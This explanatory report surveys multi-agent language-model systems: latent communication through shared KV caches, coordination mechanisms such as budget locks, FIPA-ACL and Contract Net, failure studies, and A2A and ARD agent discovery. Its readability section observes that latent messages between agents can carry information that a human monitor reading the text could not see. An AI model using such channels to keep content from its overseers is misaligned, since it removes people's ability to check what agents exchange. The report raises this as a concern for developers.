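*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes several systems that send internal states other than caches. CIPHER sends a weighted average of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary instead of choosing a single word. AC inserts the hidden state of the sender's last token into the receiver. Caches contain more than either of these, because they cover every token in every layer.

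Fu and colleagues' system, also called Cache-to-Cache, combines the caches of two different models that have read the same question. For each of the receiver's layers, a small trained network called a fuser takes the receiver's cache and the matching cache from the other model and computes an adjustment:

new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, other model's cache)

A trained switch in each layer decides whether to apply the adjustment. The two language models themselves don't change during training.

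Fu and colleagues compared fused caches with text messages, using Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three other small models as senders. The fused caches scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher, averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks. They were also 3.5 times faster with one sender and 1.5 times faster with another. With the third they were 14.4 times faster, but that figure overstates the cache's speed advantage because the sender often failed to follow its instructions and wrote very long messages.

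A control experiment suggests that most of the receiver's improvement didn't come from the other model's knowledge. The receiver's average score rose from 37.0 alone to 48.0 with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, but it also rose to 46.4 when Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the sender. Using a different model added only 1.6 of the 11 points.

LatentMAS, the system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, goes further and removes text from the agents' reasoning as well. All the agents are copies of one model, so their caches are compatible and the system needs no training. It works like this:

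1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it converts its last hidden state into the form of an input and feeds it back to itself. It does this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting states "latent thoughts".
3. The system places the agent's whole cache, including the latent thoughts, in front of the next agent's cache.
4. The next agent continues in the same way. Only the last one writes its answer in words.

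Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with teams that had the same structure but communicated in text, on nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming. LatentMAS was about four times faster. When the agents worked in sequence, it produced 71% fewer output tokens and was 2.8% more accurate on average. When specialists reported to a summariser, it produced 84% fewer tokens and was 4.6% more accurate on average. But on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 88.2% with LatentMAS, compared with 89.8% with text.

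*Swarm Telepathy* addresses a harder case, where the models come from different families and the receiver hasn't read the document. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained a network of about 300 million parameters to translate one model's cache into the other's format, then compressed the result to about the size of a text summary. Sending this instead of a summary raised average scores on the question-answering test described earlier from 42.9 to 57.8 for one pair of models, from 42.9 to 61.9 for another, and from 38.0 to 56.2 for a third. It also cut the sender's computing time by a factor of 2.6 to 6.8.

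Those scores show an advantage over summaries, but not over giving the receiver the whole document. In a separate test without compression, Alabdulkareem and colleagues compared a receiver that used a translated cache with the same receiver reading the text. When the sender was the smaller model, average performance with the cache ranged from 92% to 109% of performance with the text. The clearer benefit there was speed. Translating the cache of a 64,000-token document for Llama 3 8B took 1.3 seconds, while the model needed 8 seconds to read the document.

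### Does the receiver use what it receives?

A team can score higher with a cache than with text even if the receiver gets no information from the sender. The cache might just put the receiver in a better state for answering. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache from a different question.

In LatentMAS, giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question made almost no difference on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven tests with Qwen3 models, the right cache improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points over the wrong one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver therefore benefited from having a well-formed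 cache, even one from the wrong question.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found a larger role for the content in a similar experiment. On competition mathematics problems, a latent message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so a little under half of the gain depended on the sender having worked on the right problem. On GSM8K, the wrong message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content recovered 5.2 of them, for a net loss of 1 point. With Qwen3-8B, both effects reversed. The GSM8K tests used 100 questions or fewer, and the pattern is too unstable to support a general rule.

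These benchmarks give every agent the full question, so the sender has little to add. Cheng and colleagues also tested a task in which only the sender had the necessary information. The sender saw a newly invented list pairing four made-up names with four code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the sender's cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. With the cache from another example, it usually gave the answer that fitted the wrong list. LatentMAS can therefore carry facts, and the receiver relies on them even when they are wrong.

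Other systems did worse on the same task. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, got about a third of the answers right. Cache-to-Cache did no better with the right cache than with the wrong one. But it is meant for two models that read the same text, so Cheng and colleagues were testing it outside its main use.

The trip planner resembles the task with the invented list, because only the flight agent knows the fare. But a fare is easy to state in text. When Cheng and colleagues wrote the list into the receiver's prompt as text, Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly. They ran this test only to check that the model could do the task, but it shows that a few exact facts don't need a special channel. A cache is more useful when the sender has read a long document and can't predict which part the receiver will need.

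### Access and readability

Passing a cache between agents requires software that can read one model's internal state and write to the other's. Developers can do this with open models they run themselves. The ordinary APIs for Claude and GPT return text, so an agent that uses them can't send or receive a cache.

Copies of the same model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a trained translator (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026). In *Swarm Telepathy*, each direction between two models needs its own translator, so four agents on four different models would need 12, and replacing one model would mean training six again. Each takes less than a day to train on one GPU, but a text-based system needs none. Alabdulkareem and colleagues also tested only single handoffs. They expect repeated transfers and combined messages to be harder, because caches degrade and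 are harder to join than text.

Caches are also large. LatentMAS sends the keys and values for every position in every layer. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* presents KITE, which sends only the keys and values from the one layer most useful for the task.

A more serious problem is that latent messages are hard to read. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes a latent thought as a vector with no token ID, so it doesn't correspond to any word. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode to LatentMAS that converts latent thoughts into text, which could help a developer trace a mistake, but the text may leave out something the receiving agent used.

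For example, Alabdulkareem and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, which can process images, write a short caption for each image in a set. Llama 3 8B, which can't process images, then answered questions about them. It averaged 13.3% over five benchmarks when it received the captions as text, and 39.6% when it received the translated cache for the same captions, because the cache also contained information from the image that Gemma hadn't put into words. A person monitoring the exchange couldn't have found that information by reading the captions.

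## Which coordination mechanisms do the frameworks leave to the developer?

The frameworks leave developers to write most of the rules by which agents share resources and settle disagreements. They provide data storage, ways to pass control and limits on run length, but they don't determine which agent gets the last 200 dollars of a budget or track what an agent has promised to do. Researchers had worked out a procedure for allocating tasks by 1980, and recent benchmarks suggest that language models still benefit from explicit procedures.

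### Six jobs

Managing the dependencies between agents' work involves at least six jobs. The middle column of the table draws on the frameworks' documentation.

| Job | What current frameworks supply | What the developer still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate tasks | Graph edges, handoffs, delegation tools and manager agents | A way to compare several agents that could do the same task |
| Keep shared data consistent | A lock in LlamaIndex, reducers in LangGraph, separation between supersteps in Microsoft Agent Framework | The spending rule, and code that sends every purchase through it |
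| Record commitments | Saved state, message history and undelivered messages | A list of who has agreed to do what, and what happens if they don't |
| Resolve conflicts | Conditional edges, manager agents and requests for human approval | The rule for whose claim wins |
| Reach agreement | Group chats, and fan-in steps that collect several answers | A voting rule and a way to handle dissent |
| Detect completion or failure | Stop words, turn limits, timeouts and logs | A test of whether the result is correct |

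Allocation is trivial when there is only one hotel agent. If three agents search different booking sites, the planner's model can pick one from their descriptions, but it can't use them to determine which site has a cheap room tonight. The agents would have to make offers first. None of the five patterns in Microsoft Agent Framework or the three that LlamaIndex documents includes a round of offers, so the developer would have to build one.

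Collecting several answers is easier than deciding what to do when they differ. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe agents estimating a probability together, where criticism from peers wore down a minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. These are single cases, but telling agents to discuss a question until they agree is clearly risky.

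Failures can also be hard to detect. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs that go wrong often finish without an explicit error. For example, a travel planner could book a room for the wrong weekend and still return an itinerary that looks normal.

*Aime* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy from ByteDance, a central task list that the planner and all the agents can see. Every entry has explicit completion criteria. An entry for the hotel might require a booking reference and three specific dates. Aime beat specialised agents on tests of general reasoning, software engineering and web navigation. However, its designers also changed how the system plans and creates agents, so those scores don't show how much the list alone helped.

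### Two agents and 500 dollars

Suppose the traveller's 500-dollar budget is a number in shared state, and the flight and hotel agents run at the same time. Each finds something for 300 dollars.

| Step | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Balance on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 500 | | 500 |
| 2 | | Reads 500 | 500 |
| 3 | Buys a $300 ticket | Books a $300 room | 500 |
| 4 | Writes 500 − 300 = 200 | | 200 |
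| 5 | | Writes 500 − 300 = 200 | 200 |

The agents have spent 600 dollars, 100 more than the traveller has, but the record shows 200 dollars left. Database engineers call this a lost update, because the hotel agent's write erased the flight agent's. Both agents subtracted correctly and no step raised an error. An agent that later looks for theatre tickets would read 200 and keep spending.

A lock like LlamaIndex's prevents this by making the hotel agent wait until the flight agent has written 200. The lock has to cover the read as well as the write, because if both agents read the balance before locking, both would still write 200.

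With a version check, nobody waits. The store keeps a version number with the balance and raises it at every change. Both agents read 500 at version 7. The flight agent's program asks the store to write 200 only if the version is still 7, and the store does so and moves to version 8. The hotel agent's program makes the same request, which fails because the version has changed. It then reads the balance again and finds only 200 dollars. In outline:

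```
function reserve(amount):
    repeat at most 5 times:
        balance, version = read(budget)
        if amount > balance: return "refused", balance
        if write_if_unchanged(budget, balance - amount, version):
            return "reserved"
    return "busy, try later"
```

The store must compare the versions and write the new balance as a single step, or another agent could change the balance in between.

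The developer can also allow only one part of the program to change the balance. Each agent sends that part a request to reserve 300 dollars. It handles the requests one at a time, so it grants the flight agent's request and refuses the hotel agent's. It can be an ordinary function that doesn't use a model. In AutoGen's 2025 core, it could be an actor.

In all three designs, an agent has to reserve the money before it buys. The agents in the table bought first and updated the balance afterwards, when locking the balance was too late to prevent overspending. Because a booking can take many seconds, the program should reserve the money, release the lock, make the purchase, and restore the money to the balance if the purchase fails. A reservation also needs an expiry time in case the agent crashes before it buys.

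These mechanisms can cause new problems. An agent that crashes while holding a lock can block all the others, a failed version check may waste a long search, and no agent can spend if the owner stops working. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that studies of agents using vector databases have documented failures including write conflicts, outdated reads and competition for locks.

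None of the three designs replaces the spending rule. The flight agent got the money only because it asked first.

### Messages with a declared purpose

Long before language models, researchers built agents that exchanged structured messages. Two prominent standards were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its more formal successor FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, trace both to speech act theory, a philosophical account of utterances as actions. "The window is open" can inform someone, ask them to close it or warn them about the cold. FIPA-ACL removes the doubt by making the sender name the act separately from the content. A simplified message from the trip planner might be:

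```
(request
  :sender planner
  :receiver hotel-agent
  :content (reserve-room new-york three-nights max-180-dollars)
  :ontology travel
  :conversation-id trip-17)
```

A program can identify this as a request without interpreting the content. FIPA (2002) also specified what may follow. The hotel agent must refuse or agree, though it may skip the agreement if the job is quick. After agreeing, it must report that it failed, that it finished, or what the result was. Every message in the exchange carries the same conversation ID. The planner can cancel at any point, and an agent that doesn't understand a message can reply with a standard "not understood" message.

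These rules let a program track promises. A short function can list every conversation in which an agent agreed to a request and hasn't reported back. In a group chat, an agent makes the same kind of promise in a sentence such as "I'll sort out the room", and the developer needs another model to detect that no agent has done it.

### The Contract Net protocol

Among its other acts, FIPA defined a call for proposals. In the sample message, one agent invites another to offer 50 boxes of plums for sale. The idea of allocating work through such offers is older. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out a full procedure and demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. It has four main steps:

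1. The manager, an agent with a task to give out, announces it. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline.
2. Other agents bid. Each one checks whether it is eligible, ranks the task against others on offer and bids when it is idle. Bids are binding.
3. The manager awards the contract. It can accept the first satisfactory bid or wait until the deadline. If nobody has bid, it can announce the task again.
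4. The contractor, the agent that won the task, reports its results. It may send interim results first, and the manager can end the contract early.

In Smith's example, node 25 requested signal data from its area, node 42 offered three sensors, and node 25's award specified two of them. Any node could be a manager for one task and a contractor for another, so a contractor could split up its task and announce the parts. If a contractor broke down, its manager could detect this and announce the task again.

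Smith also planned for the case where a manager receives no bids. The manager can ask the other nodes to reply at once if they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. It can then use the replies to decide whether to wait or loosen its conditions.

Bidding lets the trip planner compare prices before anyone spends money. If two flight agents offer fares of 320 and 250 dollars, and a hotel agent offers a room for 240, a planner that waits for all the bids can choose the combination that costs 490. A planner that awards the flight first may take the 320-dollar fare for its better departure time and leave too little for the room. The protocol allows both approaches, but Smith considered it best suited to relatively independent subtasks, and the flight and hotel depend on each other because they share a budget.

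JADE, an older Java platform for building agents, includes a ready-made class for the manager's side of the contract net protocol. According to the *ContractNetInitiator* reference page, the developer fills in methods that handle the replies and can call another method to start a new round of bidding.

### Why few developers adopted the older protocols

Somebody has to write a shared ontology, a vocabulary with agreed meanings, for agents that communicate in FIPA-ACL. If the travel ontology has no term for a quiet room, the planner can't request one. Bădică and colleagues call such languages brittle for this reason and describe FIPA's standardisation effort as a failure, although the organisation had 56 members in June 2002.

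The standards also left hard problems open. FIPA's request protocol expressly excludes the effects of cancelling an action, abnormal endings and interactions nested inside others. FIPA's formal semantics defined communicative acts by what an agent believes and intends, and critics objected that nobody could verify those beliefs and intentions from outside. Smith acknowledged a related limit of Contract Net in 1980. It specifies which slots a message has, but the user still has the difficult task of working out what to put in them for a particular problem.

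Language models remove much of the vocabulary problem. A hotel agent built on one can handle "somewhere quiet, breakfast if it's cheap" although nobody defined those terms in advance. The other jobs are harder to replace with fluent conversation. Bădică and colleagues give the example of an agent that announces it will summarise the meeting notes so that the other agents don't. But if two agents start at the same moment, both may announce the plan and write a summary. An agent can also forget its own promise twenty messages later, even if it understood the promise when it made it.

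Developers can combine the two approaches by having a model write the content of a message in ordinary language and choose the act from a short list, so that the program can track requests and agreements. Older research also has a useful concept for shared data, the artifact, a lasting object that agents use and that enforces its own rules. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a shared document with an operation for locking a section. A budget with a single owner works in much the same way. By contrast, the tools that language models call usually have no lasting state of their own.

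### Where multi-agent runs fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a classification of failures, from records of actual runs. With expert annotators, they studied 150 runs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied these labels to 1,642 runs from seven systems, including AG2 and MetaGPT.

| Category | Share of failures | Main kinds |
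|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

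These categories do not map one-to-one onto the six jobs. Detecting completion looks like the most troublesome job, because not knowing when to stop, stopping too early and the two kinds of faulty checking add up to 35.9% of failures. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 10%.

The percentages are shares of labels, so they don't measure which failures did the most damage. An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 runs, found a similar split of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% across the three categories. MAST has no label for conflicting writes, so it can't be used to measure how often agents lose an update.

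Labelling failures is also a matter of judgement. *MAESTRO* found that language-model judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when they had the same evidence and definitions. Human experts also disagree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of failed teamwork on puzzles and scheduling tasks, experts assessed whether agents had properly established the facts. Their agreement was 0.398 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The failures often involved agents moving before they had confirmed the layout of a puzzle.

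### Agents that each hold part of the information

Coordination matters most when no agent can see everything. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu et al., 2026) tested this with three kinds of task. In the most revealing one, five agents had to find a 20-minute meeting slot, but each could see only its own calendar and wasn't allowed to share all of it. Each of the 200 cases had at least two possible slots, so a program with access to all five calendars would always succeed.

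Chu and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, free discussion, the agents negotiated in ordinary language and could see the recent dialogue. The second, structured memory, also gave each agent a record of its free times and of the slots already proposed or rejected. The third added a fixed procedure in which the agents searched broadly, proposed candidates and then voted.

| Model | Free discussion | With structured memory | With memory and procedure |
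|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The weakest model with both mechanisms did much better than the strongest without them. Some of the gain from memory came from code that worked out each agent's free times in advance, though in a separate test, keeping a record helped even without this code. With the extra structure, DeepSeek's agents wrote about twice as many tokens of messages as in free discussion, while Gemini's wrote slightly fewer.

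In a simpler task, two agents each held half of the evidence for a question. Typed messages, which separated requests, evidence and final answers, raised scores by 1 to 7 points across five models and cut message tokens by 45% to 73%. In a resource-collecting game, agents scored 2 to 7 points higher when they decided whether a message was needed and who should get it, instead of writing to a random teammate.

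Chu and colleagues also ran two older research frameworks, CAMEL and AgentVerse, on 60 of the scheduling cases. Depending on the model, CAMEL solved 7% to 40% and AgentVerse 13% to 38%, while the researchers' own system solved 42% to 67%. They built their system for these tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that a tailored procedure helps than that the frameworks are weak. They didn't test AutoGen, LangGraph or the other libraries in common use.

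*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far less help. It split the data for each of 30 programming problems among 2 to 100 agents and let them decide what to share and with whom. It ran each problem with every combination of three open models, six team sizes and three ways of communicating (addressed messages, broadcasts and shared files), for 1,620 runs in total. The average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

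The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 show how quickly performance fell on problems that required more communication:

| Kind of problem | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent can combine partial results, as in finding a maximum | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Neighbours pass results along, as in a running total | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

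The amount of data grew with the team, so the larger problems were also harder for one agent. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B still did better alone with all the data, scoring 80% on the hardest problems at the smallest size, against 41% for a team of two. But how much the model loses by working in a team is uncertain, because the paper's two-agent figures in that comparison average about 62%, while its main results give the same model 34% with two agents.

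Liu and colleagues then reviewed about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful. In 37% of these runs, agents submitted answers before hearing from enough of the others. For example, one agent in a team of 100 contacted only 28 others and answered 208 instead of the correct 114. In 30% of runs, agents gave conflicting answers, and in 29% they had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one problem. Agents made some attempt at verification in more than 95% of runs, successful or not, so telling them to double-check may not help much.

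The paper also argues that agents gathered nearly all the information they needed, because DeepSeek received 88% partial credit on the easiest problems but got only 62% right. Partial credit measured how many agents' answers were close to the truth, so it is weak evidence of what information they held.

Many of the problems in Silo-Bench don't require agents to talk to each other. For example, a LangGraph reducer that keeps the larger of two numbers could find the maximum across 100 agents. The benchmark is most informative about what happens when the developer provides only a communication channel.

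### Framework, standard or better model?

Researchers disagree about where the missing mechanisms should come from, and the evidence points to different answers for different jobs.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat coordination as a separate layer that developers can configure. They think it may be possible to predict which MAST failures a configuration is likely to produce, though their case studies are limited evidence for this. MASBench provides stronger evidence for building coordination mechanisms into the software, since memory and a voting procedure raised scheduling success by at least 40 points for every model.

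However, those gains came from a procedure designed for scheduling, and a general library can't supply the right procedure for every task. It could ship a spending ledger, a voting step and a Contract Net class, much as JADE did, and let the developer fill in the rules. An empty shared store is less useful. In Silo-Bench, DeepSeek did worse with shared files (31.5%) than with broadcasts (40.4%). Silo-Bench claims that files were consistently worse, but its table shows them slightly ahead for the other two models.

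A framework's lock can protect a budget only if all the agents run on that framework. If the hotel agent belongs to another company, the two sides need a shared standard for offers, commitments and cancellations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures between separately owned agents with those in MAST. Repeated steps and lost conversation history have no counterpart between separately owned agents, because each agent keeps its own context, but failing to follow the task specification becomes a more serious problem.

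Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five protocols for six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. No protocol fully supported any of them, and voting, dissent and escalation were missing from all five. Developers could add these functions to A2A, the protocol for calls between agents, by writing an extension, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one. Their list omits resource allocation, which they treat as an outcome of governance, so even a protocol with all six functions might not protect the 500 dollars.

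Cemri and colleagues doubt that better protocols would be enough, and their failure taxonomy, MAST, partly supports this. Agents repeat steps and stop too early even within a single framework, where they already share a message format. A standard could still help by requiring agents to report failure, as FIPA's did. It would have to avoid FIPA's dependence on a detailed shared ontology, but that is easier now that models can interpret ordinary language.

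Better models clearly help with some of these jobs. In Silo-Bench, the best model's success rate was more than four times the worst one's under the same conditions, and some models in AgentsNet reached consensus every time on small networks. Training models to collaborate has had narrower effects. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three open models and used MAST's labels to compare their conversations before and after. Some failures in using information became rarer, but the share of conversations with a system-design failure stayed at about 88%. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

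A stronger model may be better at detecting that it needs more information or that a cheaper flight would save the trip. It can't prevent a lost update by reasoning alone, because the hotel agent has no information about a purchase that the flight agent hasn't recorded yet. The model could make the missing mechanism easier to add by writing the reservation function for the developer, but the function would still have to be in the program before either agent spent anything.

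## How does one agent find out what another can do?

Inside a framework, an agent's only information about the other agents is a list that the developer wrote. Agents from different organisations need more than that, and two open standards now address the problem. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines a file in which an agent describes itself. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft from June 2026, defines how to search for agents and tools by task. Few organisations have published the files that either standard uses on the open web, and a client that finds a description still can't tell whether it is true.

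### A list written by the developer

When LlamaIndex hands off to another agent or AutoGen selects the next speaker, a model chooses the agent based on its name and a short description, without seeing its tools or instructions.

Suppose the developer described one agent as "Helps with travel" and another as "Handles bookings". If the traveller asks to move the hotel stay to Saturday, both descriptions fit, and the model may choose the wrong agent. A description such as "Books hotel rooms and changes existing hotel reservations" would make the choice easy. Vague descriptions are common, according to *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), an early draft of ARD.

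An outdated description is harder to notice because the program still runs normally. In LlamaIndex, the description is a line of text separate from the agent's list of tools, so changing one doesn't update the other. If the developer gives the flight agent a train search but leaves the description as "Finds flights", the planner will probably never send it train requests. If the developer removes the train search but the description still mentions it, the planner will send the agent requests it can't carry out.

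Long lists also use many tokens, because the model usually reads every description before it chooses. At 100 tokens per description, four agents take 400 tokens, but ten thousand would take a million, enough to fill Claude Fable 5.2's context window. At the Fable 5.1 price given earlier, each choice would cost $10. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* puts the number of available tools in the hundreds of thousands, while a developer who connects many tools to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, works with dozens.

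### What an agent card contains

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools.

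An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a file in JSON, which is a common text format for structured data. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. A hotel company's card with only the required fields might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Room Finder",
  "description": "Finds and books hotel rooms in New York.",
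  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
     "protocolVersion": "1.0",
     "url": "https://hotels.example/a2a"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "book_room",
     "name": "Book a room",
     "description": "Books a room for given dates, up to a maximum price.",
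     "tags": ["hotel", "new-york"],
     "examples": ["Three nights from Friday, at most $180 in total"]}
  ]
}
```

Some of the field names are confusing. The `capabilities` field covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can send partial results while it works. The `skills` field describes what the agent can do for a caller. The `version` field gives the agent's version, while the A2A version is inside `supportedInterfaces`.

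That last field lists the ways to connect, in the agent's order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The client must also send its A2A version with every request, because an agent will treat a request without one as version 0.3 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The six optional fields include the provider's details, the login methods and digital signatures.

An A2A skill is less precise than an MCP tool, which can have a schema for its inputs. The skill has a free-text description, tags and sample requests, so a program can't determine from the card above where to put the $180 limit. The planner's model would write the limit into a message, and the hotel agent's model would have to interpret it.

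MCP lets an agent find out what a server offers, but only if the agent already has the server's address. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes how the July 2026 version simplified this process by using direct discovery instead of the handshake that used to open a session.

### Three ways to obtain a card

An agent's owner can publish the card at a fixed path on its own domain. For the hotel company, the address would be `https://hotels.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* notes that this reduces the problem to finding the agent's domain. That is still a large problem for a trip planner that needs a hotel agent but doesn't know of this company.

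A registry is a searchable catalogue of cards from many owners. The planner could look there for agents with a hotel skill. A registry can also restrict what it returns, so a company's employees might get a full card and outsiders a shorter one.

The third option is direct configuration, where the developer puts the card or its address into the program. This works well for a few known partners, but the developer is again writing the list by hand.

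A2A sets no standard interface for registries. The A2A Project's page, written in 2025, does not specify how an agent registers or how a client searches, and Ghumare confirmed in September 2026 that version 1.0 had not changed this. A planner written for one company's registry may therefore need new code to search another's. HKU SPACE's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* explains that organisations that want to link their registries need a separate connector for every pair. Twenty registries would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connectors, whereas with a shared format each registry would have to support only that format.

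### A search engine for agents

ARD tries to supply the missing interface. It covers A2A agents, MCP servers, ordinary APIs and written skills, each of which is still called through its own protocol. The details below come from the draft of 28 May 2026. The current version, 0.91 of 26 August (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026, *ARD Specification*), is still a proposal. It describes entries differently but keeps existing files valid.

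An organisation starts by publishing a catalogue file called `ai-catalog.json` at a fixed address on its domain. The hotel company's file might contain this entry:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:ai:hotels.example:rooms:finder",
  "displayName": "Room Finder",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "https://hotels.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "find a cheap hotel room in Manhattan",
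    "book three nights in New York"
  ]
}
```

A client can see from the `type` that the address leads to an A2A card. The sample queries, ideally two to five, help a registry match the entry to requests in ordinary language. Registries crawl the web for catalogue files, much as search engines crawl it for pages. A publisher can also point to its catalogue from its web pages or its records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses.

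The trip planner then sends a registry a search request:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "book a hotel in New York for three nights",
    "filter": {"type": ["application/a2a-agent-card+json"]}
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

The registry returns up to five matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. The planner chooses one, fetches its card and calls the agent through A2A. Only the results enter the model's context window, so the size of the registry doesn't affect the length of the prompt.

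The `federation` setting controls whether the search goes beyond one registry:

- With `none`, the registry searches only its own index.
- With `referrals`, it also returns the addresses of other registries, and the client decides which to search.
- With `auto`, it searches the other registries itself and merges the results.

Bu and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants to book a flight to Tokyo and file the expenses. The company's registry returns an internal expenses agent and a referral to a public registry, where the employee's agent finds a flight-booking agent.

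Each registry calculates its own scores, so a 95 from one and an 88 from another may not be comparable when a client merges them. Finding the right registry to ask is also hard. AGNTCY (2026), an open-source directory project that Cisco supports, says federation is a single line in the specification but "a distributed-systems problem in practice". Its directory spreads the index over many servers. A lookup first finds the records that match a skill, then the servers that hold those records.

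ARD also lets a registry check who published an entry. The identifier must contain the publisher's domain name, here `hotels.example`. The publisher can add a cryptographic identity, which the registry checks belongs to the same domain. This is optional so that individual developers can publish without setting one up. The domain may identify a platform instead of a developer. In one of the draft's examples, a developer called Alice hosts a weather agent on Hugging Face, and the agent's identifier contains Hugging Face's domain.

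### Who backs ARD and what they have built

Eleven organisations released the public draft on 17 June 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* names them as Cisco, Databricks, GitHub, GoDaddy, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon were not among them, although Amazon's cloud division, AWS, commented on the draft, according to HKU SPACE. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* notes that, unlike A2A, the project had no foundation, charter or working groups. The catalogue format it builds on does have a working group at the Linux Foundation.

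Three contributors had working software on the first day. GitHub's agent finder lets Copilot search a public catalogue or a company's private registry for tools and agents while it works. Hugging Face's Discover Tool searches several ARD services for skills and MCP servers. AGNTCY added ARD to its directory, but in June the directory didn't yet support ARD's search request, the one function the May draft requires of every registry. It could only list its entries through ARD, and listing is optional in the draft.

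Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform includes a commercial registry called Agent Registry. It hosts and searches agents, skills and MCP servers, and companies can use it to control which ones their agents may reach. In June Google promised support for ARD "in the coming months". AWS hosts A2A agents through Bedrock AgentCore, so they can work with agents in other clouds.

Google also made it easier for publishers to check their own catalogues in September, when it added an ARD test to Lighthouse, its tool for checking websites (Southern, 2026, *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*).

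ARD may not remain the only approach. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation took in Agent Name Service, an open standard that uses DNS to identify and find agents, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026).

### How many agents have published a card?

Very few public websites have an agent card. In November 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues reported that they had probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 different valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

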